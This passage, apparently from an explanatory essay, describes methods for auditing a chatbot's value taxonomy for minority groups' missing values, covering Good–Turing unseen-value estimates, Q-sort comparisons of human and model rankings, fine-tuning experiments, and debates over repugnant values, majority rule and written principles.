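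Some quality measures discourage rare entries. *LOGOS* (2025), a method for finding themes in interviews, scores a list partly by the share of its entries that get used on new data. Deleting a value that only a small community mentions would usually improve that score.

### Estimating what nobody has mentioned yet

Coverage compares the taxonomy only with values that somebody has already mentioned. To estimate how much is still unseen, the team can borrow a method that Alan Turing devised while working to break the Enigma code and that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. As Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, explain, the estimate is

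$$U = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

where $N_1$ is the number of values that came up exactly once and $n$ is the total number of mentions. $U$ estimates the probability that the next mention will be of a value that hasn't come up before. The idea is that the sample only just caught the values mentioned once, so if there are many of them, it has probably just missed many others.

| | Mentions | Values mentioned once | Estimated share unseen |
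|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,900 | 35 | 1.8% |
| Group B | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Both together | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

The combined estimate of 3% suggests that the interviews are nearly complete, but in group B, one in four further mentions would still be of a new value. The count of 60 is correct only if no value mentioned once in one group also came up in the other. If some did, the combined estimate would be even lower. Group B's estimate is high largely because the team has collected only 100 mentions from it, not necessarily because it has more values than group A. More interviews would bring the estimate down.

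The margin of error is also wide for a small group. If $N_2$ is the number of values that came up exactly twice, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{N_1 + 2N_2}}{n}$$

With six such values in group B, this is $\sqrt{37}/100 \approx 0.061$, so the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 37%. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) found estimators whose average squared error is about 80% of the Good–Turing rule's. This improvement is worthwhile, but interviewing more people from group B would help much more.

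The team can use the estimate to put limits on coverage. Suppose values with a proper entry in the taxonomy account for 60% of group B's mentions. The values seen so far make up about 75% of what the group would mention, so the taxonomy covers at least about $0.75 \times 0.60 = 45\%$ of it, and about 70% if it also covers everything still unseen. Reporting a range of 45% to 70% is more honest than reporting 60%.

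The rule does not work after a frequency cut-off. The cut-off deletes every value that came up only once, so $N_1$ is zero and the list looks complete. The rule would not work on the 301 published values of DailyDilemmas, for example, because each appears at least 100 times. Spelling variants make the list look less complete than it is, since "judgement" and "judgment" might each count as a value mentioned once. The team has to merge variants and keep the full counts before applying the rule.

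The formula also assumes that mentions are a random sample. Ten values from one person are not ten independent mentions, so the team should recalculate the estimate leaving out one person at a time and see how much it changes. If everyone in group B takes a value so much for granted that nobody mentions it, the rule can't detect it.

### Comparing weights

A taxonomy can have an entry for everything group B values and still give those entries almost no weight. To check this, the team needs to know how people rank the values, not just whether they approve of them. One suitable method is the Q-sort, in which people sort statements into columns from highest to lowest priority, with a fixed number of statements in each column.

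*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares the value structures of people and models. The researchers asked 35 people living in 22 countries to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, with room for only eight statements at each end. Twelve models ranked the same statements 20 times each. The people's answers fell into three viewpoints, which the researchers called empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. The researchers then mapped the statements for people and for each model, and used two measures to compare each model's map with the people's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, no model scored above 0.38 on one measure or 0.18 on the other.

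These scores are hard to interpret. The human map is based on differences between people, while each model's map is based on differences between its repeated runs. Two of the Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, so they had no map. A simpler comparison, between a model's average ranking and the closest human viewpoint, also found little agreement (a median correlation of 0.14). But rewording the instructions for GPT-5.1 changed its average ranking so much that it couldn't agree closely with any human viewpoint under both wordings. The correlation between the two versions was only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at another.

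The sorting task is probably most useful in an audit when people do the sorting. Members of group B could sort the values on the reference list, and the team could compare the resulting order with how often each value appears in the draft training data. Zheng and colleagues based their English statements on existing theories, so their set would miss any value outside those theories.

The team also needs rules for when a measurement of weights in models' answers is good enough to report. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) set such rules for a study of 35 model configurations on four sets of situations. A result counted only if at least 80% of the data in every set was usable. The sets were weighted equally so that one with 3,000 situations couldn't outweigh one with 104, and the researchers never scored missing evidence as zero. An audit could apply the same rules to groups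 of people.

The *STONIC* team also had five automatic scorers label the same answers. One found a value in 53% of them, while the others found one in 96% or 97%. With one scorer as the reference, the other four named the same leading value between 31% and 82% of the time. Wu and Piper caution against treating such labels as the truth and use them only to compare one set of texts with another. Even a comparison needs more than one scorer, because a scorer that misses tradition will miss it in every set.

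The question format also affects which answer a model favors. In one situation, GLM-4.7 rated an answer about support and financial advice highest, chose a different answer in pairwise comparisons, and wrote about legal options and safety when it answered freely. The team should therefore measure weights with the kind of request the chatbot will receive.

### Checking the definitions

For each value that matters to group B, members of the group should read the taxonomy's definition and judge whether it describes what they mean by that value. Rather than just ask them to approve it, the team could show the definition without its label and ask what they would call it in their own language. If the definition of "family responsibility" makes most readers think of paying school fees, it doesn't match filial piety, even if the coders recorded a match.

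Muthugala and colleagues ran a small check of this sort for LKValues. They asked five Sri Lankans from varied backgrounds whether the survey was representative, and all five approved. This is weak evidence, because even if one in five Sri Lankans would object, there is a $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ chance that all five people would approve. With 14 people, that chance falls below 5%.

### Training small models with and without the added values

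The company now knows which values are missing, but not whether adding them would change the chatbot's advice. To find out, it can train two copies of a small model, one with examples of the added values and one without. A third copy, trained on examples of other values in the same language, would separate the effect of the added values from the effect of extra training in that language. The LKValues experiments couldn't separate these effects.

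The new examples should probably go into supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tracked their positions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, often very early. Later training on standard preference data changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. Preference training had an effect when the researchers used pairs of answers that clearly differed in values. A company that adds filial piety through preference data therefore needs pairs in which only one answer gives real weight to the duty.

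The proportion of examples matters too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three small models on answers to American opinion questions. They mixed the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven proportions from 0% to 100%. On questions the training data covered, the models favoured the answers of the group with the larger share by more than that group's proportion in the data. This effect was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. The models also moved towards that group's answers on questions the data didn't cover, but by less.

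Further supervised fine-tuning on balanced data could undo the lean, but direct preference optimisation mostly preserved it unless the new data clearly favoured the other side. Some methods couldn't remove the strongest leans with any mixture of data. So it is much better to test the proportions on small models first than to correct a large one afterwards. Small models may not predict exactly how a large one will behave, but they can show whether the added examples have any effect.

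The company should also check any model whose answers it uses as training material. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that smaller models picked up a larger model's preferences even when they trained on its answers to tasks with no explicit opinion questions. A chatbot could therefore inherit preferences that an audit of its value list would miss.

### Publishing deletions and dissent

The last step is to publish what the team removed or couldn't agree on. This includes every deleted value with its count and the reason for deleting it, both coders' matches, the results for each group, and any definitions that group members rejected. The LKValues team published the scores of the values it dropped, so readers can see that anti-corruption was probably rejected because of a fault in the question. Very rare values might identify individuals, so a team may have to describe some only in general terms.

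### Whether repugnant values belong on the list

An audit will find some values that the company doesn't want its chatbot to promote. For example, several people in group B might mention a form of family honour that requires daughters to obey their brothers.

The best argument for listing family honour is that a model needs to recognise it. A young woman who writes that her brothers are "worried about the family's name" may be in danger, and a model without a category for this kind of honour could treat her message as an ordinary quarrel. Huang and colleagues found "dominance" and "amorality" useful for much the same reason. Letting the team delete whatever it finds repugnant would also give its own culture a veto. For example, the Chinese Value Survey includes chastity in women, which some people consider oppressive and others consider a religious duty.

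The best argument against listing a value such as obedience to one's brothers is that lists of values are rarely used only as descriptions. Once a value is listed, a program may write thousands of examples for it without anyone considering whether it should. The LKValues procedure, in which every explanation supports a value, would produce texts praising such obedience. Other researchers may also reuse the list without reading the warnings, much as a later study took "girlfriend" from DailyDilemmas as a value.

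Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses. The company can keep the value on the list it uses to recognise and test things, and leave it off the list it trains the model to promote. Somebody still has to choose the values for the second list, and survey results can't determine that choice. Zheng and colleagues similarly say that their own scores measure resemblance to a particular group of people and don't define a correct morality.

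### Who decides when groups disagree

Majority rule counts everybody equally, is easy to explain, and prevents a handful of respondents from putting a value on the list. A chatbot needs a default answer when it knows nothing about the user, and the answer most people would accept is a reasonable choice.

The case against it is that a majority threshold removes minorities' values from the list, and training can then reduce the influence of whatever remains, as the mixing experiment found. Liu, Xu and colleagues consider it desirable for a model to favour neither group. But giving groups equal influence gives each member of a smaller group more influence. If group B is 5% of the population and gets half the examples, each of its members has 19 times as much influence as a member of group A. Somebody also has to decide which groups to include. Liu, Xu and colleagues represented each group by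 its majority answer, so their balanced mixture still left out Democrats who disagree with most Democrats.

Much of this conflict disappears if the company treats the list and the weights separately. Adding group B's values to the list takes nothing away from group A, so a value could qualify if enough people in either group hold it. The groups compete only over weight, when two values conflict in a user's situation. The chatbot can ask the user what matters to them in some of these cases. In the rest, the company has to choose, and it should say who chose and which group objected.

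### Whether a complete list is possible

The interviews that Weller and colleagues analysed give good reasons to doubt that a list of values is complete. It took a median of 75 people before the next person was likely to add less than one new item, and most topics had a long tail of items that only one or two people mentioned. In one set, 50 people named 560 different things that mothers do, and the researchers estimated the full number at 951 with one method and 1,631 with another. Values in family life may well be as open-ended. Lin and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers from different institutions drew up substantively different lists of themes from the same interviews. Muthugala and colleagues say that their 40 values aren't a complete catalogue of Sri Lankan values.

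An audit doesn't need to find every rare value. Researchers in 18 countries looked for gaps in Schwartz's ten broad motives and found no eleventh, and auditors can find most of the specific values that many people share with a few interviews. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* cites research in which 12 interviews were enough to find the themes in a fairly uniform group, and 20 to 40 were enough to find themes that cut across sites and cultures.

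The 95% figure from ten interviews makes this look a little easier than it is. Weller and colleagues identified the most salient items from 20 people and then checked how many the first ten had named, so those ten had helped produce the list they were checked against. In a new sample of ten, a value that 20% of people would mention has an 89% chance of coming up, and one that 5% would mention has a 40% chance. A complete list is therefore unrealistic, but a team can afford to aim for every value that at least 5% of each group would mention, and can test whether it has succeeded.

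### Whether written principles make the list unnecessary

Some developers might prefer to skip the list and train on written principles. A principle such as "take the user's family obligations seriously, as the user understands them" covers filial piety, *izzat* and obligations that no interviewer has heard of, which is a serious advantage if complete lists are impossible. Developers can also include in a principle the reasons an obligation should sometimes give way, which they can't do in a list of names. A model trained on a large share of the world's writing can probably already describe filial piety, so training may need to supply a reason to consider that value more than a label for it.

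A model still has to interpret the principle. If its default answers lean towards self-expression, it may take "family obligations" to mean a weekly phone call. Models also disagree about what written principles require, as they did over the homeschool curriculum without evolution. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found such cases using a machine-generated taxonomy, so such a taxonomy can reveal problems in principles that look clear.

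A model trained on good principles might handle group B's values well without seeing them on a list. The company can find out by giving such a model scenarios based on the values that the taxonomy lacked and asking members of group B to judge the answers. If they are satisfied, the company doesn't need to add examples for each value, but it still needs the reference list to know which scenarios to write.
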